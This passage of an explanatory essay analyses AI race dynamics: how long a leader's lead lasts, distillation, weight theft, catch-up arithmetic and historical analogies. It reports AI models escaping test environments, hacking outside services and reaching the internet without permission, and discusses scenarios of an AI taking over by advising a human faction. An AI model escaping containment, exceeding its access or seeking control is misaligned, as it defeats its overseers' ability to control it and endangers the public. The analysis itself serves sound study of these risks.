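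| Pace of AI progress | What a six-month lead is worth at the old pace | Leader's advantage in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 6 months | 3 times |
| 3 years in one | 18 months | 32 times |
| 10 years in one | 5 years | 100,000 times |

According to Forethought, it took six years to get from GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs but not reason reliably, to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. A five-year lead would represent almost as much progress. Even at the median speed-up, with no further acceleration, a six-month lead would be worth two years of progress at the recent pace, because software advancing eight times as fast would make AI progress overall about four times as fast.

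These figures are averages, so if progress kept accelerating through the year, the leader would end it more than five years ahead. The four-month results, which need no averaging, are that a follower exactly four months behind on the same path would have about a 40 per cent chance of being at least three years behind at some point, measured at the old pace, and about a 10 per cent chance of being at least ten years behind.

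Both conversions assume that the follower gets none of the leader's ideas early, so sharing or theft would shrink the gap. And if the limits of software are only six years of progress away, a leader that is five years ahead has almost no room left to improve, and the follower reaches the same limits six months later.

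## How could a later system close the gap?

A follower that takes the same path as the leader at the same pace stays six months behind. To catch up, it has to copy some of the leader's work, think faster than the leader, or wait for the leader to slow down.

### What a follower can copy

A follower benefits even from learning that something works. Suppose ten approaches to a problem look equally promising, only one of them works, and each takes a month to test. The leader needs 5.5 months on average to find the right one, while a follower that learns which one it was needs one month. A follower that learns only that one of the ten works still knows that the search is worth finishing. A leader reveals that much whenever it demonstrates a product.

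| Channel | What the follower gets | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Public demonstration | The knowledge that something works | The method and a training run |
| Published paper | A method, often incomplete | Engineering and a training run |
| Staff who change jobs | A method, and knowledge of what failed | A training run |
| Bought access | Use of a finished model | A model of its own |
| Distillation | A model that imitates the leader's answers | A model to train, and the chips to train it |
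| Stolen weights | The finished model | Chips, and the skill to run and improve it |

The first three channels save research time but not training time. A large training run can take three months or more, so a follower that hires the leader's best engineer today is still at least that far from having the leader's model.

A laboratory can buy access to the leader's model and use it immediately, for example to write its own code. But the access lasts only as long as the leader is willing to sell it, and the leader chooses its customers. Google at first offered its strongest model only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

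### Learning from a rival's answers

A follower that buys access to a stronger model can use distillation to train its own model, which it keeps even if the access ends. It sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This does not require the stronger model's weights. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of roughly 670 per account, so many of the accounts may have looked like ordinary busy customers.

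In June, Anthropic said that operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba had run the largest distillation campaign against it so far. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA jointly accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, as Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) puts the number at six. Anthropic separately attributed further campaigns to seven laboratories.

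China called the American claims unfounded and said that the whole industry uses distillation. Tian Feng, a former dean of the Chinese AI company SenseTime's Intelligence Industry Research Institute, made the same point in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) and added that the accusations were meant to hold China back. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the opposite view. The practice is not confined to China. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) cites a newspaper claim that the American company Thinking Machines used other companies' models, including one of Moonshot's, to generate early training data.

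Distillation happens, but it is much less clear how much it helps a follower. Anthropic says it gives competitors powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them. But the accusations give counts of exchanges and accounts, which, as EconoTimes points out, do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI. Observers have suspected that distillation was behind the sudden progress of DeepSeek in 2025 and of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 2026, both of which came close to the best American models but did not quite match them.

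A change to one benchmark suggests that the followers may have been further behind than they looked. In late October, Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index to include many more secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks, and Chinese open models dropped by tens of per cent overnight, according to *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, an article in the Czech business newspaper Hospodářské noviny. A model trained on another model's answers might do better on familiar kinds of question than on new ones. The newspaper attributes the drop to a new mix of tasks that suits expensive American models, which would make it partly a result of test design. And on one test of office work, Moonshot's newest model scored higher than Google's best.

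A leader can close suspicious accounts, but followers have also bought logs of legitimate customers' conversations with the model, which is much harder to stop. The leader could instead keep its best model private. Anthropic said the campaigns it found targeted generally available models. If a leader uses each new model privately for three months before selling it, and a follower needs another two months to collect answers and train on them, the follower ends up with an imitation of a model the leader had five months earlier. If the leader is making ten years of progress in one year, that five-month lead equals more than four years of progress at the old pace. The leader would lose three months of sales on every model.

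### Taking the weights

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of an AI race would get far enough ahead to dominate the losers. One of their reasons is that catching up may be easier than advancing. If each further gain in capability takes more compute and data than the last, the leader needs more of both for its next gain than followers need for theirs. Followers can also distil the leader's model.

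A rival could also catch up by stealing the leading model's weights. On a scale of five security levels, a company at the highest level could withstand a determined operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it very unlikely that quick fixes over a few months could bring them to level 4 or 5. If a state can steal the weights whenever it likes, it can always catch up, provided it has the skill to use and improve the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI could supply some of that skill.

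The theft itself could be quick. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills one terabyte:

1 terabyte = 8 trillion bits

8 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

Once inside, a thief with an ordinary fast connection could copy in an afternoon a model that took months to train. If the company limited outgoing data to one megabyte per second, the copying would take 11.6 days, which would give the company much longer to notice.

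Stealing the leader's weights would erase its advantage in models but not in chips. Forethought gives the example of a company that runs 30,000 expert-level systems. A thief with a tenth of that company's hardware could run only about 3,000. The thief also gets only a snapshot, while the leader keeps improving the original. One theft is enough to keep the two level if they have equal hardware and skill, but otherwise the thief has to keep stealing.

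A stolen model is a useful product even before AI does most of the research, but after that point whoever runs it can also use it to continue the leader's research.

### Do secrets leak fast enough?

These arguments depend on copying keeping pace with research. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that it would not. Even if research became 10 to 100 times faster, the same kinds of people would still work in the same kinds of companies and governments and use much the same internet. He therefore expected leaks and successful spying to become only a little more common. He was not very confident, because new technology could make spying either easier or harder. His example is the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb.

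If everything the leader does reaches the follower in usable form after six months, the follower never falls more than six months behind in clock time, however fast the leader goes. But the leader's capability lead can still grow as progress accelerates.

Bostrom's 2014 book adds two obstacles, which Wu (2022) summarises and disputes in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*. First, an AI project may leak less than a human organisation, because its parts share one set of goals and have no reason to sell secrets or change employers. Second, even a follower that can watch everything the leader does needs time to switch to the better approach. It may have to change its equipment, redesign its system and restart training, and that may give the leader all the time it needs.

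Events in 2026 cast doubt on the claim, which Wu accepts, that AI systems would keep secrets perfectly. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Nothing in the article suggests that an agent passed secrets to a competitor. But a system that escapes its enclosure could take information with it, and a project can't assume that its AI shares its owners' interests.

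Wu replies that nobody knows whether switching would take long enough for the leader to win. Followers also do not have to wait for a leak, because they start from the same public science and may make the same discovery soon afterwards. They may not even need the whole discovery, because Wu thinks it usually takes less time to build something that can resist a dominant power than to become one.

The main weakness in Kokotajlo's argument is that a follower would have AI too. Suppose the follower's six-month delay consists of one month to obtain a secret and five to understand and use it. If its AI does the second part ten times as fast, the delay falls to about six weeks. Copying should be easier to speed up than invention, because the copier starts with clues.

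Breaking into the leader's systems might get faster too. In October, OpenAI described how it had set teams of AI agents to break out of its own restricted environments. They found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web relies on. Agents that can do this may also be able to break into secure systems. A leader can use the same methods to find its flaws first, as OpenAI did, and it has the more capable agents, but an attacker could still get in through a single serious flaw that the leader missed.

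How much a follower's AI helps depends on how far behind the follower is. The capability lead grows while progress accelerates, so a follower that plans to use its own AI to copy the leader would do best to start early.

The comparison with the atomic bomb also fits stolen weights less well than stolen methods. The Soviet Union stole bomb designs but still had to build its own reactors and produce its own plutonium. A follower that steals weights already has the product, and doesn't need to manufacture anything else if it owns enough suitable chips.

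### Thinking faster than the leader

A follower could also catch up without copying anything, if it thinks faster. Let the leader run at speed factor s<sub>1</sub> and the follower at s<sub>2</sub>, and suppose for now that progress depends only on the total amount of thinking. When the follower has been running for a time t, the leader has been running for t plus its head start:

leader's thinking = s<sub>1</sub> × (lead + t)

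follower's thinking = s<sub>2</sub> × t

The follower catches up when the two are equal, which gives:

t = lead × s<sub>1</sub> ÷ (s<sub>2</sub> − s<sub>1</sub>)

Take a leader at 100x with a six-month start and a follower at 150x:

t = 0.5 × 100 ÷ (150 − 100) = 1 year

Suppose the leader thinks at 100x human speed and the follower starts six months later at 150x. The follower catches up after a year, when each has done 150 subjective years of thinking. At 101x it would need 50 years, and at 100x it would never catch up.

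For a given lead, the time a follower needs to catch up depends only on the ratio between the two speeds. A follower at 15x would take as long to catch a leader at 10x as a follower at 15,000x would take to catch a leader at 10,000x. OpenAI's Ultrafast service runs at up to 14 times its standard speed. At that ratio, a follower would close a six-month lead in two weeks.

A faster follower can catch up sooner by copying the leader's work. If one running at 150x can copy half of the leader's first 50 subjective years of work without spending any time on it, it catches up in six months instead of a year. If the two run at equal speeds, copying halves the gap in thinking, which then stays constant.

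But progress also depends on waiting for experiments, which makes up a tenth of the work, measured at human speed, in the earlier example of Amdahl's law. The same formula applies if we replace each speed factor with the overall speedup. The table shows how long a later system would need to overtake a leader that runs at 100x and is six months ahead.

| Follower | If only thinking counts | If a tenth of the work is waiting |
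|---|---|---|
| 150x | 1 year | almost 18 years |
| 1,000x | 20 days | 6 years |
| 100x, with waits half as long | never | 7 months |

A faster follower barely gains on the leader if both wait equally long for every experiment. Even without a speed advantage, a follower overtakes the leader within months if it can halve its waiting time, for instance because it has more chips for experiments or needs fewer experiments.

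### Where the extra speed would come from

The most obvious way to catch up is to use more compute, though with current models that mostly provides more copies rather than a faster mind. Suppose the follower runs 50 per cent more copies than the leader at the same speed. If the work divided perfectly among the copies, the follower would catch up in a year. If the copies got in one another's way as much as researchers do in Forethought's model when λ is 0.5, its research would go only 22 per cent faster than the leader's, and catching up would take a little over two years.

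Better chips can make each mind faster, as Cerebras wafers do for OpenAI's models. A follower that got such hardware first, or designed its own, could outpace a leader tied to older machines. The advantage would last until the leader bought or built the same hardware, which could take years if it needed a new factory.

A more efficient method may be the follower's best chance, because the follower needs no supplier's permission to use it. Equally capable systems already differ widely in how much work they do per task. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found that Google's Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored the same on its index at the end of September, but Argon averaged 62,000 output tokens per task and Astra 27,000. If both produced tokens at the same rate, Astra would finish 2.3 times as fast. By the formula, a follower with that advantage would close a six-month gap in under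 five months.

Costs can also fall quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. By the company's own figures, it beats GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark of professional work at less than a third of the cost (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). If the cost reflects the computing involved, the same chips can now do more than three times as much of that work.

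The leader can use all these resources too, and it will often get them first. It has had six more months to look for more efficient methods. It can show investors the better product and outbid its rivals for chips. If both systems get faster as they improve and follow the same path, the follower reaches 150x half a year after the leader did and is never the faster of the two.

The follower's extra speed therefore has to come from an advantage that does not come from being ahead. The follower may belong to a much larger company or have a government behind it. It may also have few customers, which lets it use more of its compute for research, while a leader with hundreds of millions of customers has to use much of its compute to serve them. Or the follower may happen to pick a more efficient design.

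### When further progress costs more

A leader may slow down because the next step in capability is harder than the last. Suppose the first step takes one unit of compute and each later step takes twice as much as the one before. Ten steps then take 1,023 units in total, and nine take 511. A leader with twice the follower's compute is one step ahead, and it stays one step ahead if both double their compute.

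That does not bring the follower level with the leader, but it means the leader's extra resources give it very little advantage. Wu goes further and imagines a leader that hits a bottleneck and almost stops, so the others catch up. The follower's chances are best if the bottleneck comes from the leader's method. If it comes from the problem itself, the follower hits it too, half a year later and with roughly the same abilities as the leader. The follower can also benefit from arriving second, because it can see which approaches have stopped producing gains and try another.

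Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow for an exception to their argument. Better algorithms may not have the diminishing returns that compute and data do. If each system finds training methods that make the next one much more efficient, and those gains do not shrink, the leader could still get far ahead.

### Stopping for safety

A leader can also choose to slow down because it is no longer sure it can control what it is building. The same formula gives the time the follower would then need to catch up. Suppose both projects need two months to build each new generation of AI, and the leader then spends another two months checking it while the follower checks nothing. The leader now moves at half the follower's speed and loses a six-month lead in six months.

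An AI that designs its own successor might have the same worry as its owners, since the system it builds could turn out to have different goals. If it cares about its goals, it has a reason to hold back until it can check that the successor shares them. In the meantime, it could run on faster chips or make more copies of itself, neither of which should change its goals, and avoid new designs that it does not understand. Its thinking would then get faster but stay about the same in quality.

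The follower gains from the leader's hesitation to build a successor only if the follower is less careful. A rival AI with its own goals would have the same reason to hesitate, and if both hesitate equally long, the gap stays the same. A rival that is reckless or has no lasting goals to protect would go ahead. But a leader that expects such a rival has less reason to wait, because waiting could give control of the future to a system it trusts even less than its own successor.

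### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026 while it was one of the leading developers. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (the training stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI wrote that its largest planned run was still on hold and that the new security rules had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

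The second pause came after the research model escaped to the internet in September. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, 11 days later according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). During the pause, it moved the work into offline environments, which OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes. Earlier in the year, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review. OpenAI told them that it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but they said in October that they had not verified the fixes.

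In late September OpenAI also held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later.

Google moved ahead in the rankings during that time. Argon drew level with GPT-6 Astra on 30 September. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the revised index on 28 October with 59 points, one more than Claude Opus 5.5 and two more than GPT-6 Astra. Argon's 53 and Carbon's 59 come from different versions of the index, so the six-point difference doesn't measure Google's progress. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* concluded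 that Google "may have finally caught up" after OpenAI and Anthropic had led for most of the year.

The training pauses probably explain little of this. Large training runs take months, so Google must have done much of the work on both models before OpenAI's September pause. Before Argon, Google had also gone over seven months without releasing a proprietary model above its smaller Flash class, so some catching up was to be expected. The shelved release is a likelier cause, since OpenAI had no new top model to compete with Carbon for almost three weeks. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored, and OpenAI may have kept using it internally.

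OpenAI says it had recovered by 17 November. It reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the same test of professional work, at about 5 per cent of the estimated cost per task. The comparison is slightly uneven because Fable's score leaves out nine of the 122 tasks. Anthropic was also less free to exploit the pauses than a careless rival might have been, because it had reported security incidents of its own and both companies had said that it would make sense to pace development.

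The two pauses add up to 25 days. Even a complete stop of that length would have left most of a six-month lead, though it would have wiped out a three-week lead. If OpenAI had been making ten years' progress in one year, the same stop would have set it back by about eight months of progress at the old pace. A pause that has little effect today could therefore set a developer back much further during an intelligence explosion.

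Permanent safeguards may slow a leader more than short pauses do. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the work it monitors. If OpenAI monitored all its work this way and a rival monitored none, OpenAI would run at 1 ÷ 1.2, or 83 per cent, of the rival's speed, and the rival would close a six-month gap in two and a half years. OpenAI monitors only some of its work this way, so the rival would need longer.

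## How long have leads lasted, in past technology races and in AI so far?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union raced each other to build nuclear weapons, missiles and spacecraft. Bostrom compared six of these races in his 2014 book and found that the losing superpower was between one month and five years behind the winner.

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Gap | Next countries |
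|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 49 months | UK 1952, France 1960, China 1964 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 36 months | UK 1957, China 1967, France 1968 |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 4 months | France 1965, China 1970, UK 1971 |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | 1 month | China 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 4 months | UK 1968, China 1971, France 1985 |
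| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | 60 months | UK 1979, France 1985, China 2007 |

Three of the six gaps between the superpowers are under half a year and three are at least three years, so none is close to the median of 20 months. Each superpower led at times, and the Soviet Union was first with satellites and human spaceflight. Countries further back usually took much longer. China, for example, sent its first astronaut into space 42 years after the superpowers.

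The length of a gap also depends on what counts as success. The two dates for the fusion bomb are a year apart, yet Bostrom gives a gap of 36 months, probably because the Soviet device of 1953 got most of its energy from fission. The Soviet Union tested its first full hydrogen bomb in November 1955, 36 months after the American one. Alan Shepard flew in space a month after Yuri Gagarin but did not go into orbit. The first American to orbit the Earth flew ten months after Gagarin.

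Most technologies do not produce races like these. Bostrom chose technologies with military or symbolic importance, and both superpowers spent heavily on them. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* says that Thomas Edison may have won the "race" for electricity, and he got rich, but the balance of power did not change and every developed country now has electricity. The essay makes this comparison for the case in which AI is a normal transformative technology, a case that believers in an intelligence explosion reject.

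Whether a lead of a few months is long enough depends on the takeoff. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover, where it begins to drive most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A leader with a six-month head start reaches strong superintelligence three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. On this timeline, the leader reaches strong superintelligence before the follower's crossover if its lead is longer than three months. Five of the six Cold War gaps were longer than that.

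### Why the second project is rarely close behind

Bostrom doubts that competition can reduce the typical gap to almost nothing, because some projects will always have better staff or happen on better ideas. In a note, he treats the delays between projects as random draws from a normal distribution and points out that the expected gap between the first and second shrinks very slowly as more projects join. The table shows how much it shrinks if each project's finishing date varies independently with a standard deviation of 12 months.

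| Serious projects | Expected gap between first and second |
|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5 months |
| 3 | 10 months |
| 5 | 8 months |
| 10 | 6.4 months |
| 100 | 4.3 months |

Bostrom expects only a handful of serious competitors for any one technological goal. But AI developers read the same papers and hire from one another, so their finishing dates are not independent and should fall closer together than the table suggests.

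Secrecy can prolong a lead. China kept silk production to itself for over two thousand years and made revealing the technique punishable by death. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, is a more recent case and closer to AI because it needed no factory. Academic researchers discovered two of its main ideas in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known both since the early 1970s without publishing them.

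Their lead lasted a few years, and the academics caught up without knowing anyone was ahead. We know about it only because Britain later confirmed it. Other secret leads may never have come to light, so the historical record probably makes leads in pure ideas look rarer than they were.

### Four years with the only atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. The Manhattan Project, which built it, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or building operators. The Americans worked with Britain and Canada but hid the project from the Soviet Union, another ally. Soviet spies infiltrated it anyway, and one of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of that design.

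Even with a lot of help from spies, the Soviet Union did not test its bomb until August 1949, 49 months after the United States. Without them it would presumably have taken longer. Bostrom notes that the second country in these races often benefited from espionage and public information, and that fear of falling behind can spur a follower on.

For those four years the United States was the only nuclear power, but it did not take over the world. Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage, or could have built one. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who favoured launching or threatening a first strike.

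The American government instead proposed a bargain, the Baruch Plan of 1946. The United States would have given up its monopoly and put nuclear technology, along with uranium and thorium mining, under an international agency. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin saw that the Soviet Union and its allies could easily be outvoted, and rejected the plan.

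One explanation for the restraint is that the United States had too few bombs. Members of Grace's reading group disagreed about this. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs while the Soviet Union was in disarray. Another replied that the Soviet Union had good air defences and had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. He guessed that losing a few cities would only have given it a reason to overrun the rest of Europe.

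A second explanation is risk. One reader argued that the United States would probably have refused a 50-50 gamble between world domination and destruction. Moral restraint may also have mattered, because a war of conquest would have killed enormous numbers of people. Bostrom says the costs of such a war would have been "almost unthinkably large" even during the monopoly.

No single person controlled the bomb, either. The scientists who built it answered to the military, the military to the government, and the government to voters. Grace points out that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group inside the project would have found it hard to do so. Bostrom adds that conspirators have to fear one another. If 60 people out of 100 seize power, 35 of them could later push out the other 25, so each of the 60 has a reason to uphold the existing rules.

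These explanations are compatible, but they have different implications for AI. If the shortage of bombs was the main reason, a four-year lead in one weapon was not enough. If the main reason was restraint or divided control, the lead may have been large enough, and a more ruthless or more unified leader might have used it. The shortage is a better explanation for the first year or two than for 1949, when the arsenal was larger. Nobody tried to turn the monopoly into world rule, so we can't tell whether it would have worked.

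### Would thirty years have been enough?

Kokotajlo claims that a 30-year lead would have allowed one country to conquer the world, mostly because weapons went out of date so quickly. He says that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and that one ship of a new type could defeat an entire fleet of the old type. He expects that only the supply of ammunition would limit newer planes in a dogfight against planes 30 years older. He also thinks any great power of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted.

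But they would have resisted, and by his own account several leading nations always kept one another in check. No country has been 30 years ahead of all its rivals, so nobody can test the claim directly.

The nearest thing to a test of how much a technological lead matters is a war between armies with unequal technology. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks, and had plenty of time to dig in. But the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in about 100 hours.

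Situational Awareness argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology was in the Gulf War. For the shorter lead to be worth as much, military technology would have to advance about 7 to 30 times as fast as it did before that war. Some forecasts of an intelligence explosion imply even faster progress in software, but weapons also need factories and field tests.

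The Gulf War is good evidence that a 20-year lead can win a battle, but much weaker evidence that it can conquer a country. Iraq fought almost alone, and the coalition drove its army out of Kuwait but left the Iraqi government in power.

Britain, the first country to industrialise, tried to keep its lead by passing laws to stop its machines and skilled workers from leaving. Kokotajlo recalls that spies and entrepreneurs still got blueprints and expertise past the customs officers. He argues that an AI project could do better, because an entire economy is much leakier than one company. This is plausible, though a company that sells its product to the public reveals more than a secret project does.

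New technology took much longer to reach countries that were further behind. According to ChatGDP, a blog on economic development, income per head was about five times as high in Britain as in Mali in 1800, and is about 25 times as high today. The 1800 figure is rough because there is no estimate for Mali before 1950, so the blog uses estimates for West Africa. Today's figure adjusts for lower prices in Mali. At market exchange rates, income per head is 45 to 50 times as high in Britain.

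New technologies now reach poor countries sooner than they used to. ChatGDP cites work by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri on 25 technologies in 139 countries over about two centuries. Poor countries got the internet roughly six years after rich ones, and personal computers and mobile phones six to eight years after. But countries increasingly differ in how intensively they use a technology after it arrives. The smartphone took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa.

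Similarly, an AI developer that matches the leader's model may still have far fewer chips to run it on, so comparing only their models can make the race look closer than it is.

Britain's closest rivals industrialised within decades, so Mali's experience is a poor guide to theirs. A technology can spread quickly to the nearest competitors and very slowly to everyone else. In an AI race, a close second might prevent the leader from dominating, but countries far behind both could still end up with little influence.

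ChatGDP applies the same reasoning to a future in which AI automates the economy. It supposes that the richest economies take 15 years to automate fully, that their growth rises to 18 per cent a year, and that poorer countries follow the same path ten years later. After 25 years, average incomes in the poorer countries are about a fifth of what they would have been with no delay. One commentator on a draft thought even this was too optimistic, because many countries never finished adopting earlier technologies such as electricity.

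History also suggests that self-reinforcing growth doesn't guarantee a permanent lead. In a passage quoted by Econlib, the economists Charles Jones and Paul Romer discuss a model in which a larger population finds more ideas, and more ideas support a larger population. By about 1300, China had the world's most advanced technology and a large, integrated population, so the model implies that it should have stayed ahead, but it fell far behind Europe. Jones and Romer suggest that China's institutions stifled innovation and kept out foreign ideas for more than 500 years.

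The feedback loop between people and ideas took generations, which gave institutions time to go wrong. An AI lead might be decided within a year or two, but a leader could still lose its advantage through bad decisions, even while its technology kept improving itself.

### Cortés and Pizarro

In the sixteenth century, Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire in Mexico and Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Inca Empire in Peru. Each set out with a few hundred men against an empire of millions. A member of Grace's reading group offered these conquests as examples of a decisive strategic advantage, and argued that it was not a fluke because it happened twice.

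Others objected that technology was only part of the reason. The Spaniards took rulers hostage, and they carried diseases to which they, unlike their opponents, were immune. Local enemies of the two empires also joined them in large numbers, so their forces grew far beyond the original few hundred. Many of these allies wrongly expected to keep a favoured position afterwards.

Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have local help too. Its takeover might look more like a world war between human factions than like robots fighting humans, with the AI advising one faction and somehow ending up in charge. This is a good answer to the objection about allies, but not to the one about disease. Disease weakened the empires without any skill on the Spaniards' part, so an AI would need similar luck or a weapon of its own.

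The two conquests are also famous because they succeeded. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida with much the same weapons, and only four reached Mexico. A few hundred well-armed men could overthrow an empire under the right conditions, but their weapons did not guarantee success.

Neither empire had time to copy its attacker, but Japan did have time, and it borrowed European technology and military methods. By 1914 it was the only power outside Europe and its former settler colonies that would stand up to European armies and navies.

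### Seven weeks at the top

Leads in AI have been much shorter since GPT-4's. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch AI's count of how long each model has held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. The longest lead in that period was OpenAI's o1's, at just over three months.

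These figures measure how often a model sets a new record, not how far behind rivals are. If one company were five years ahead of everyone else and released a better model every seven weeks, the median stay at the top would also be seven weeks. The count is by model, so it includes times when a company beats its own record, as recent scores from Epoch AI show.

| Release date | Highest-scoring model | Developer | Score | Weeks until a higher score |
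|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 | 8 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 | 2 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 | 2 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 | 7 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 | – |

The top model changed four times in these 19 weeks, but in two of those changes OpenAI replaced its own model. OpenAI led for 17 of the weeks and Google for two. Google's lead is uncertain because its model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored less than a point above OpenAI's, and Epoch's error range for Gemini's score is about 154 to 165.

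Even allowing for these doubts, leads have clearly become shorter since GPT-4. No company's model has since stayed unbeaten for anything like a year. The Decoder gives two possible explanations, that GPT-4 was an unusual leap and that competition has become fiercer, and both may be right.

### How far behind the followers are

A better measure of a lead is how long a follower takes to reach the leader's earlier score. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The average gap in score was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

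Those two models came out eight and a half months apart, so a gap of eight points can correspond to quite different lengths of time. Another pair of models gives a time gap between those two lengths. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5.

The gap between countries is longer. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute put two Chinese open models 4 to 7 months behind on cybersecurity tasks. These estimates are not independent, since many of the best open models are Chinese and the estimates therefore overlap heavily.

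All of these estimates depend on which tests are used. Chinese open models, for example, fell on the Artificial Analysis index when it was revised. Published scores also leave out models that companies use only internally. If the leader waits three months before releasing each model and the follower releases immediately, a measured gap of four months means the follower is really seven months behind.

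With the numbers in Bostrom's example, a four-month lead would be just long enough, because the leader would reach strong superintelligence one month before the follower reached the crossover. With a seven-week lead, the follower would reach the crossover almost six weeks before the leader reached strong superintelligence. Current estimates of the lead thus differ enough to change the answer, even if we knew how long the takeoff would last.

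These gaps are also hard to apply to an intelligence explosion for a more basic reason, which is that AI would then be quickly improving AI. Atomic bombs did not help design better bombs, and steam engines sped up invention only over decades. Today's AI gaps come from a period when people still did much of the research and companies sold their best models, which gave followers something to copy and so kept the gaps short.

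If AI progress became ten times faster and almost all of the extra speed came from shared ideas, a four-month gap could shrink to about 12 days. If each company kept its ideas secret, the gap could stay at four months, which would be worth more than three years of progress at the old pace. The present gap is compatible with either outcome.

So far, the growing automation of AI research has not visibly separated Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, whose best public models were still almost level at the end of October. But we would not expect a gap yet if all three are automating their research at about the same rate.

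## Could the leader make its lead permanent?

A leading developer can stay ahead permanently only if it uses its lead to do something its rivals cannot undo. It could disable their projects by force, or grow so much richer than everyone else that their projects no longer matter. Its rivals may anticipate this and act first.

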